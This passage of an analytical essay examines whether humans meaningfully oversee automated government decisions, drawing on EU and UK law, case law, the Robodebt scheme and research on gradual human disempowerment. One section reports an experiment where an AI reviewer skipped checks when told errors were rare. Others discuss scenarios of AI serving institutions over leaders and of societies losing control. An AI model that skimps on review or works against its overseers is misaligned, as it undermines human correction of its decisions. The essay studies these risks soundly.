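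Cases where officials agree with the system's recommendation need checking too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits, which could catch an official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them. Darapaneni and colleagues would require officials to give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This might help at first, but staff could easily end up pasting in the same sentence every time.

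An operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software. This is a good rule if there are enough cases. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of finding nothing to correct in 50 cases, but almost no chance in 1,000. An agency also needs an independent estimate of the error rate, perhaps from a second team that decides a sample of cases from scratch.

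Records can't show whether an official who agreed with the system checked the case first, unless the approval was implausibly fast. If nobody has ever refused, they also can't show whether a refusal would have worked. To find out, the agency has to change something and see what happens. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests of oversight will range from simple checklists to experiments that take a lot of resources. Some useful tests take little effort, such as entering a refusal in a dummy case and checking the next morning whether it is still there.

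### Planted errors and randomised advice

An agency could test whether officials check recommendations by putting known errors into some of them and counting how many the officials catch. It should use old files or stop the decisions before they reach anyone, since a planted error in a live benefit claim could leave somebody without money. It should also count objections to correct recommendations, because an official who objected to everything would catch every error.

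*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind on experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out.

Suppose benefit officials performed equally well with software that was wrong in 2% of cases. In 1,000 cases, they would catch about 9 of the 20 errors and object to about 98 correct recommendations. That might be acceptable if an objection only led to a second look, but if it reversed the decision, the officials would cause far more errors than they corrected. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the risks that oversight should reduce include those created by human intervention.

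Planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns of this in its own experiment, where the reviewer was an AI model whose instructions stated the costs of checking. The plan was to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that drafted the documents made no natural errors in 140 briefs. The reviewer's effort also depended on the error rate stated in its instructions. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, it looked something up in every review. People may behave differently, but officials who hear that managers are planting errors will probably check more than usual for a while.

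Officials can affect outcomes in ways other than catching errors, so an agency could also measure how much a recommendation changes their decisions. It could vary the recommendation at random in borderline cases where either answer is lawful. If officials refused 70% of applications when the software recommended refusal and 40% when it recommended approval, the recommendation would be changing at least 30 decisions in every hundred. The agency couldn't get this figure from ordinary records, because the software and the officials often rely on the same facts and would agree in many cases even if the officials never saw the recommendation.

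Showing advice to some people and withholding it from others is an easier method to defend. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen that compared decisions made with and without a risk score. The score didn't make participants more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions.

Researchers have used some of these methods on working government systems. They counted overrides in Sweden, compared decisions on either side of a cut-off in the American bail court, and hid a score at random in the Colorado child-protection trial. But Douer and Meyer demonstrated their measure on an imaginary weapon and with students. The results on empowerment and goal-based power above come from mathematics and simulations.

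In Colorado, Douer and Meyer's formula would have been as misleading as an override rate. Knowing a child's risk score would not have helped predict the social workers' decision, so the formula would have given the social workers a value of about 1, as if the software had contributed nothing.

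## How law separates real from token human involvement

Lawmakers have mostly tried to secure human control through wording rather than measurement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee government software, and sorts them by what each mainly requires.

Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many other countries have imitated. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal system is likely to have a high impact, and Allegheny County tells the public that its supervisors have full discretion over which child-welfare calls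 to pursue. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for important decisions. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

These counts describe Green's collection, not the world's laws. Ten of the fourteen documents about discretion concern American risk assessments that Green included because they were controversial.

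Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding somebody to press a button, and most high-stakes systems already have a human at the final step. Discretion doesn't help if officials use it badly, as most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did. Few reviewers may be able to provide "meaningful" input. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training failed to remove automation bias.

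Green's more serious charge is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again within two years, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then its accuracy matters however much discretion the judge has.

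Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators hadn't chosen to buy it.

Some guidance in Green's survey treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Green replies that an agency should fix or stop using a system that needs a lot of overriding. Such guidance would also count against careful staff who have good software.

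The Detroit case is good evidence that human review can shift blame. Green has less evidence that human review leads governments to adopt bad software, because the examples show agencies citing it in defence of systems they already wanted. Nobody knows whether they would have given up those systems without that defence. Green's survey also predates the more encouraging Colorado trial. Green would still allow human review, but would require agencies to present evidence for it publicly before they adopt an algorithm.

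### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception is a large one for governments because they can ask their own legislatures for the authorisation.

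European regulators warned early on, in guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same line in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had cut off because it suspected them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court treated the review as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what those staff knew or were qualified to do. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

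The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline because it regarded the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the lender chose whether to lend.

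The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had made no decision, or from the lender, which didn't know the scoring method.

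After this ruling, a court has to ask both whether a person took part and how much the result depended on the software. Douer and Meyer's formula measures something close to that dependence. The ruling also makes an official's motive matter less. If she follows a score because overriding it would get her into trouble, she still draws strongly on it.

The judges didn't say how strong "strongly" is. Swedish caseworkers seldom departed from recommendations to search alone but rejected more than half of those to join a programme, so the first recommendation might count as an automated decision while the second probably wouldn't. It was also unclear at first whether the ruling covered a single agency that runs the algorithm and employs the staff who use it, because then there is no separate lender and no gap between the two. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court soon suggested that it does. The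 court sent a case about the national employment service's algorithm back to a lower court, to establish how far counsellors' decisions depended on the algorithm's estimate of a jobseeker's prospects. (The service had defended the algorithm as a mere "second opinion", as Green reports.)

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what people can find out about such a decision. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

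These rules work well against the kind of pre-commitment in which software produces a verdict on a person and an official accepts it. They may protect the housing tenant less, because the note of her phone call came ninth in the search and the software retrieved only eight documents. The draft letter demanding £6,000 is arguably a verdict on her, and an official who signs it unchanged draws strongly on it. But if the official read the eight documents and wrote her own letter, a court might well find that the official had decided for herself, even though the missing note settled the result.

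Plans such as the council's split between three programmes and the director's ambulance rota resemble the case in the ruling even less. They affect thousands of people, but neither is a decision about a particular person, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even if the official signs without looking.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act deals more with what overseers are able to do than with how they make each decision. It applies to high-risk systems, including many that authorities use to assess benefit claims, investigate suspects or examine asylum applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to choose not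 to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, thinks rules like these are valuable because they make people ask what oversight consists of, instead of just checking that a human is present. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but was writing in a personal capacity. Cleo's authority would fail, because a refusal that software reverses overnight doesn't override anything. Ben's system could pass, because Article 14 is about what a design makes possible and he could have read the proposal.

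The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks like the weakest part. Training didn't fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from bad advice, and a warning seemed to make little difference to the European professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

The strictest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. Since police and border agencies are likely to be the main users, the exception could cover most uses.

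Article 14 does not address what an overseer can fall back on if she overrides the system. An ambulance director could have all the powers it lists and still be left with one ambulance at the central station if she used them. The article also does not require anyone to show an overseer the alternatives that the software rejected.

Under the Act's 2024 text, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds of government system described above, so overseers may not have to meet this standard by the original date.

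The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight by its results. EDPS (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By this standard, most of the American bail judges provided no meaningful oversight, however often they overrode their algorithm. The standard is useful for evaluating a whole system, but it doesn't work for a single decision because people usually can't tell whether one override made things better. An official also shouldn't lose her authority over a case because her colleagues are inaccurate.

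### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone, with some restrictions, mainly on the use of sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

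Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This idea is now in the UK statute, while in the EU it is found in guidelines and case law. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets a minister declare by regulations, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful involvement. A future government could in principle use this power to declare that rubber-stamping counts as meaningful involvement.

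The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted a fuller test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. Under this test, a human should review each decision while the review can still affect it. The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did.

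Closing a clinic isn't a decision about a person, so suppose the four officials' software instead selects individual patients to lose their home visits. Under the ICO's draft, Ada passes, but Ben fails because he reviews nothing, and Cleo fails because she can't influence the outcome. The draft requires both guidance control and the power to bring about a different result.

Dev also fails the test. The ICO doesn't count designing or building a system as involvement, because it happens long before the system makes a decision about anyone. That seems right for a patient who wants somebody to look at her case. But Dev's choice of objective determines most of the results, and the test doesn't check how he made it. Spot checks don't count either, because they let some decisions go out without any human seeing them.

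The draft also has an exception for simple rules. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the machine that rejects a card is only applying a decision a human has made. An agency might try to apply the same reasoning to a fixed income limit in a benefit system. The ICO elsewhere includes tax assessments and benefit refusals among significant decisions, so it's unclear which rules count as simple. If fixed limits fall outside the provisions, the provisions will protect people least where someone has most fully decided the outcome in advance.

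The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so Ben's refuse button meets the standard even though he never presses it.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention, which people can request after a solely automated decision. If an agency persuades the regulator that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, people affected by its decisions lose the right to request human intervention. They may have other rights of appeal, but someone who gets a poor review that counts as meaningful involvement could be worse off than someone who gets no review at first and a proper one on request.

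These criteria are not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents them as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

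Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has asked for something stronger. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, recommends a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick quotes the committee as saying that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. By Crick's account, it wanted reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system hasn't simply shaped. Crick adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

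Most offices would find it hard to satisfy the committee's idea of independence, because an official can't easily show that a recommendation didn't shape her view unless she recorded a provisional decision before seeing it. The government had two months to respond to the committee but, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, made no commitments in that time.

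### Fettering, delegation and the duty to inquire

UK judges were dealing with token decisions long before officials had software. An authority with a discretion must not fetter it, which means committing itself in advance in a way that stops it from considering the individual case. A decision-maker named in a statute also can't pass the decision to someone else without legal authority. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, applies both rules to automated systems. Because it is a lecture and not a judgment, it isn't legally binding.

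The leading case on fettering is *British Oxygen* (1971). A ministry had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25. The company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. It lost because an authority may adopt a policy as long as it will still listen to somebody with something new to say. By this reasoning, a cut-off in software can be lawful if somebody can hear the exceptional case and depart from it.

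*Lavender* (1970) concerned a company that wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister had the power to grant permission, but his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An official who refused every application that software marked for refusal would be in a similar position to the housing minister.

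Civil servants lawfully take many decisions in a minister's name, under a principle from the *Carltona* case of 1943. Sales warns against assuming that this principle extends to software. An official could lawfully use software as an aid if she shows that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. Sales also suggests limiting AI to triage, in which it flags cases for a human to examine in detail. That may still be risky, since nobody examines the cases it doesn't flag.

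These rules apply to the council's 1% margin. Suppose the law gives the finance director discretion over the last £1 million, and the manager of programme C brings her an unusually strong case for all of it. If she answers only that the rule allows £215,000, she has probably fettered her discretion. The rule would be easier to defend legally if the council treated it as a general policy and was willing to make exceptions. The legal minimums for the three programmes are not open to this challenge, because a legislature is entitled to remove discretion it gave.

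Sales also gives an argument on the other side. Courts increasingly accept that consistent policies are good for the people subject to them, and in some circumstances a person has a right to a decision under the published policy. A director who departed from the 1% rule for one manager would have to be ready to explain the exception to the other managers.

The *Tameside* case (1976) established a duty to inquire. Voters in Tameside had elected a council that promised to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish selection, which he could do only if the new council was acting unreasonably. He lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

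This is the closest the older law comes to addressing the problem of selected information. A tenant could argue that it was unreasonable for the authority to demand £6,000 after reading eight of 140 documents, especially if staff knew that the search often missed records of phone calls. But courts mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority would have stopped there. A court might well accept a search that finds the decisive document nine times in ten, even in a case where the search missed it.

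The Court of Appeal was stricter in *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of live facial recognition in South Wales. Equality law required the police to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software might be biased by race or sex, and they hadn't done so. The police pointed out that an officer looked at every match before anybody acted on it. The judges ruled that this check didn't replace investigating the software itself, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

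Sales proposes that courts examine whether an official considered how relevant the software's inputs are to the decision, how accurate it is in live use, how much the factors it leaves out matter, and how uncertain its causal assumptions are. Asking about inputs could have exposed the problem with the American health algorithm that used predicted costs as a proxy for patients' needs.

Proving any of this is difficult. In judicial review, courts seldom hear witnesses or order an authority to disclose documents, and rely instead on its duty to explain itself candidly. Sales expects that claimants will have to obtain design documents, expert evidence and sometimes the code within short time limits. Even a claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision, which may be the same as the first.

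### The "principal basis" test in the United States

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) quotes the memorandum's definition, under which AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an assessment of the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, adequate training for staff, and a chance for people to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

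The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) concluded that several of its tools were not high-impact, despite being presumed so, because it didn't fully rely on their output when it made decisions. Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. The wording supports that view, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. An agency that doesn't fully rely on a tool's output may therefore still be using it as a principal basis.

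Froude's main example is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software picks out objects in the camera's view, assesses whether they are likely to be people and alerts border agents. DHS argued that the software "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

An agent still has to look at the person before making an arrest, and in that sense a human makes the decision. But the agent is there because of the alert, and a person the software overlooked may never meet an agent. DHS could test its argument by counting in its records how often agents ignore an alert and how many encounters begin without one.

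Froude also argues more broadly, and less convincingly, that people can't unsee what software has shown them, so it becomes part of the basis for whatever they do next. That is true of almost anything an official reads. If it were enough to make a system high-impact, every system would be, and the word "principal" would have no purpose.

The exemption is also circular. The memorandum's safeguards for high-impact AI include training the people who work with it. If DHS avoids the high-impact label by pointing to its human reviewers, it also avoids the requirement to train them.

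### A shortlist with the best option missing

Suppose a housing officer has to find a flat for a homeless family. Forty are empty, and the law lets her offer any suitable one, but the software shows her only the three with the highest scores. She reads the family's file carefully and chooses one of the three. She could have refused them all, but then the family would have stayed in a hostel. The best flat for them, next to the hospital where the mother has dialysis, ranked eleventh, so the officer doesn't know about it.

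Imagine that all of these rules applied to her.

| Test | What it examines | Would it catch the missing flat? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Presence: whether a human took part | No, because she chose the flat |
| The SCHUFA ruling | Influence: how strongly the result depends on the software | Possibly, but the ruling concerned a score, not a list of options |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Competence and authority: whether she understands the system and can override it | Only in part, because she can reject the list without ever seeing the rest |
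| The UK's draft criteria | Influence, authority and competence in each case | Only if the "relevant data" include the other 37 flats |
| Fettering and delegation | Authority: whether the person with the discretion was free to use it | Yes, if her managers forbid her to go outside the list |
| *Tameside* | Inquiry: whether she took reasonable steps to inform herself | Yes, if any reasonable officer would have asked what else was empty |
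| The American "principal basis" test | Influence, as the agency itself assesses it | It would probably trigger the safeguards, but training and appeals don't lengthen the list |

The bar on fettering discretion is best at showing how far the software narrowed the officer's choice, because it compares the three flats she was shown with the forty the law allowed. The data protection rules cover only what she did with the software's output. She read the file and made a real choice between the three flats, so under those rules her involvement looks meaningful.

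The officer's managers could avoid the fettering problem by adding a button marked "search all flats". She would be allowed to press it, but with four minutes for each family she would hardly ever do so. The family would have to rely on *Tameside* and persuade a court that no reasonable officer would have stopped after three flats. They would also have to find out that the eleventh flat had been empty, which they are even less likely to know than she is.

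The same family would have a much weaker case if Parliament had required housing authorities to offer only the three flats with the highest scores. The officer would then have no wider discretion to fetter and no reason to inquire about a flat she couldn't offer. Her choice would be as narrow as before, but it would be lawful unless it breached human rights law.

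## How control can be lost across a whole government

If Parliament limited housing officers to the three flats that the software scored highest, voters could still elect a new Parliament to lift the limit. The officer's narrow choice would matter less as long as somebody else could change the arrangement. But changing it might be difficult if the housing authority no longer employed anyone who could match families to flats without the software, or if other services had come to rely on its scores.

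A person or a public can control a single case, a system or the whole arrangement. A tenant or official controls a case if she can change the result for one person. A minister or council controls a system if they can alter or withdraw the software. A public controls the whole arrangement if it can, through its government, change the goals of the state's systems and how much the state relies on them, and will still be able to do so after the next election.

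### How switching off becomes unaffordable

Suppose a benefits agency has 400 caseworkers who each decide 500 claims a year. It buys software that decides most claims, and over ten years it lets its staff shrink to 40 as people retire. The minister still has the legal right to withdraw the software. But the remaining staff could decide only 20,000 of the 200,000 claims each year, and perhaps fewer because they are out of practice.

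Other systems start to use the benefits agency's results. The housing authority's software treats a benefit award as proof of a low income, the schools' software uses it to grant free meals, and the tax office uses it to check returns. Withdrawing the benefits software would then disrupt four services, all of which may have cut their own staff. If each service had an independent 90% chance of coping by hand for a month, the chance that all four would cope would be about 66%, and with ten connected services it would be about 35%.

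The fallback therefore gets worse every year, even if the software never improves. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a person with a veto accepts worse proposals as the fallback gets worse. A minister is in the same position when her supplier doubles its price or refuses to change the software's objective, because the supplier knows she won't carry out a threat to switch the software off.

She could still recover. If each experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, the staff triples annually, and the agency grows from 40 caseworkers back to 360 in two years. Even starting from four, it would reach 324 in four years. It could keep the software running in the meantime. Recovery becomes much harder if nobody is left to do the training, if the recruits have no real cases to practise on, or if every government leaves the expense to the next one.

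Some states may lack a fallback from the start. Engin, Gordon and colleagues point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that a state can hold formal authority over a system without the technical means to verify what it does. They think the problem is worst in the Global South, where governments often depend on infrastructure they don't control and regulate companies with far greater technical and legal resources than their own. A ministry in that position could keep all 400 caseworkers and still be unable to inspect or change the software.

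### Why states need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from a government's services to its whole relationship with its citizens. They argue that states, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work and cooperation, so they can't neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

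States need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator has to staff the security forces with people who might refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Weber feared that bureaucracies would become an iron cage, but they also depended on the people who worked in them.

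AI could reduce each of these needs. If machines did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies. It could use automated surveillance and weapons in place of some police and soldiers, and software to draft and interpret its laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. The comparison suggests a tendency, not a fixed rule, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

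A state that saw the danger might still find it hard to limit its use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in jobs that machines do better to fall behind their rivals in wealth and military strength. Agencies will want to save money, and rulers may prefer software to officials who take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle. Control can be lost this way without any AI system seeking power or anyone planning it.

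People also cannot count on one part of society to repair another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are prosperous and still vote, but their votes have little effect on government decisions. In the extreme outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs, and the loss of control is permanent.

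A state's need for people has never reliably protected them, since states that relied on human officials have carried out genocides. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such states can do terrible things. They claim only that a state that needs people will eventually collapse if it fails to meet their basic needs, and that AI could remove this limit.

### Objections and replies

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either require misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that people didn't want it to have, or end with a few people holding all the power. If AI does what its owners want, the heads of the leading states and companies have little reason to let themselves lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and would have strong reasons to cooperate.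 Davidson guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This objection narrows the claim but gives most people little reassurance. Davidson agrees that states may stop looking after citizens whose work they no longer need. A president might then keep real control of the government while voters and most officials had only nominal control.

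Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* questions whether future AI will be loyal to individuals. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments, and Kulveit expects the process that produces them to shape whose interests they serve. The state's AI might then put the institution's interests ahead of even the head of government's. Formal power has become empty before. British monarchs still have to approve every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708. But monarchs resisted losing their power, and Parliament had to fight a civil war, execute one king and depose another. Today's leaders might also resist.

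Davidson also doubts that people would lose economic power. Even without wages, they would own the companies and could tax any income that AI systems earned. Kulveit's essay compares such replies to a shell game. People answer a worry about the economy by pointing to the state, a worry about the state by pointing to democratic culture, and a worry about culture by pointing to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems would be losing their need for people at the same time, which is a good reason not to treat them as independent safeguards. They won't necessarily fail together, though, because systems that now serve people fairly well could also help keep each other that way.

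Davidson also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better evidence and better AI to help. That time lasts only as long as people are still able to respond. In the benefits agency, the warning sign is that experienced staff are leaving, and they are the people who would have to act on it.

Davidson's last point is that handing decisions to AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also holds that delegation by itself isn't disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. Under this test, a government that automated nearly everything could still be in control if it were able to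 reverse that decision.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret events and react to them, sometimes in advance. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take over could likewise start a political conflict before that happens. Jedlička thinks such conflicts could slow, redirect or reverse the adoption of AI.

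Jedlička's claim that the scenario lacks meaningful opposition is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, and argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent it. But they say much more about why resistance might fail than about when it might succeed.

### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a more specific route to the same outcome, through three linked processes. The paper is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. "Policy myopia" is the habit of focusing on visible crises and neglecting slow dangers.

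A government can lose control in three stages, beginning with captured attention. Systems that select information to engage people favour sudden, emotional events, so governments spend their money and effort on those. Lost capacity follows, because repeated emergencies use up the budgets and experts that long-term planning needs, until officials can no longer challenge what the software recommends. The third stage is locked-in values. Objectives written in 2026, for example, still direct the state in 2050, although people's values have changed, because nobody has the skill or standing to revise them. The government is then even less able to resist the next wave of outrage.

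Sahoo puts the loss of capacity into an equation:

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-0.08\,D_t-0.09\,u_t).$$

Here $C_t$ is officials' capacity to contest and change the software's recommendations in year $t$, $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate, and $u_t$ is 1 if their capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. A government that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its capacity a year and has about 16% left after ten years. In Sahoo's simulation, this government passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years if capacity decays more slowly and 8 to 12 if it decays faster.

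In Sahoo's model, any delegation wears capacity down and nothing restores it, because the equation leaves out hiring and training. Sahoo treats the collapse of capacity at every speed as a sign that the result is robust, but the collapse follows from this omission. The model can't represent the agency that rebuilt its staff from 40 caseworkers to 360.

The decay rates come from research on topics such as outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting, and some of that research is a poor fit. For example, one of Sahoo's sources for how fast unused skills fade is the psychology article "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".

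The paper's only dataset covers American federal budgets. By Sahoo's classification, annual spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. (Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent more than $2 trillion in 2007.) These figures don't measure any AI system or officials' ability to overrule one, so the paper describes a scenario without measuring it. All three processes could still be real, and a government could look for each one separately.

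### Robodebt

Governments have sometimes taken systems back, and these cases show what that required. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared old benefit records with tax returns to find people who had been overpaid welfare. According to Austaxpolicy, it calculated many debts by averaging a person's income over the whole year, with less human investigation than before.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year, correctly reporting no earnings for that period. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights of the year. She appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and the software calculates a debt that she doesn't owe.

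The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. One department had legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The legal magazine LSJ reported that the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found no evidence that this advice reached the department in charge of the scheme at the time.

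People won their own cases without stopping the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme continued even though tribunals struck down the use of averaging many times and several oversight bodies held inquiries. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), a government lawyer advised in March 2019 that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The department then recalculated the debt from her actual income and dropped it, so the court had nothing to rule on. Masterton controlled the result in her own case, but the department kept control of the system by conceding, and the scheme went on for another eight months.

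Another recipient, Deanna Amato, brought the test case that succeeded. In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averages. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late in 2019, and the scheme ended in 2020.

Several things made this possible. Victims received notices demanding money, so they knew they had something to contest. The law had its own rules for calculating income, which gave judges a standard to hold the scheme to. The courts were independent of the department, and at least one claimant got as far as a ruling. Stopping the averaging was also tolerable, because the department could work out debts from people's real earnings, as it did for Masterton, and nobody would lose a benefit payment.

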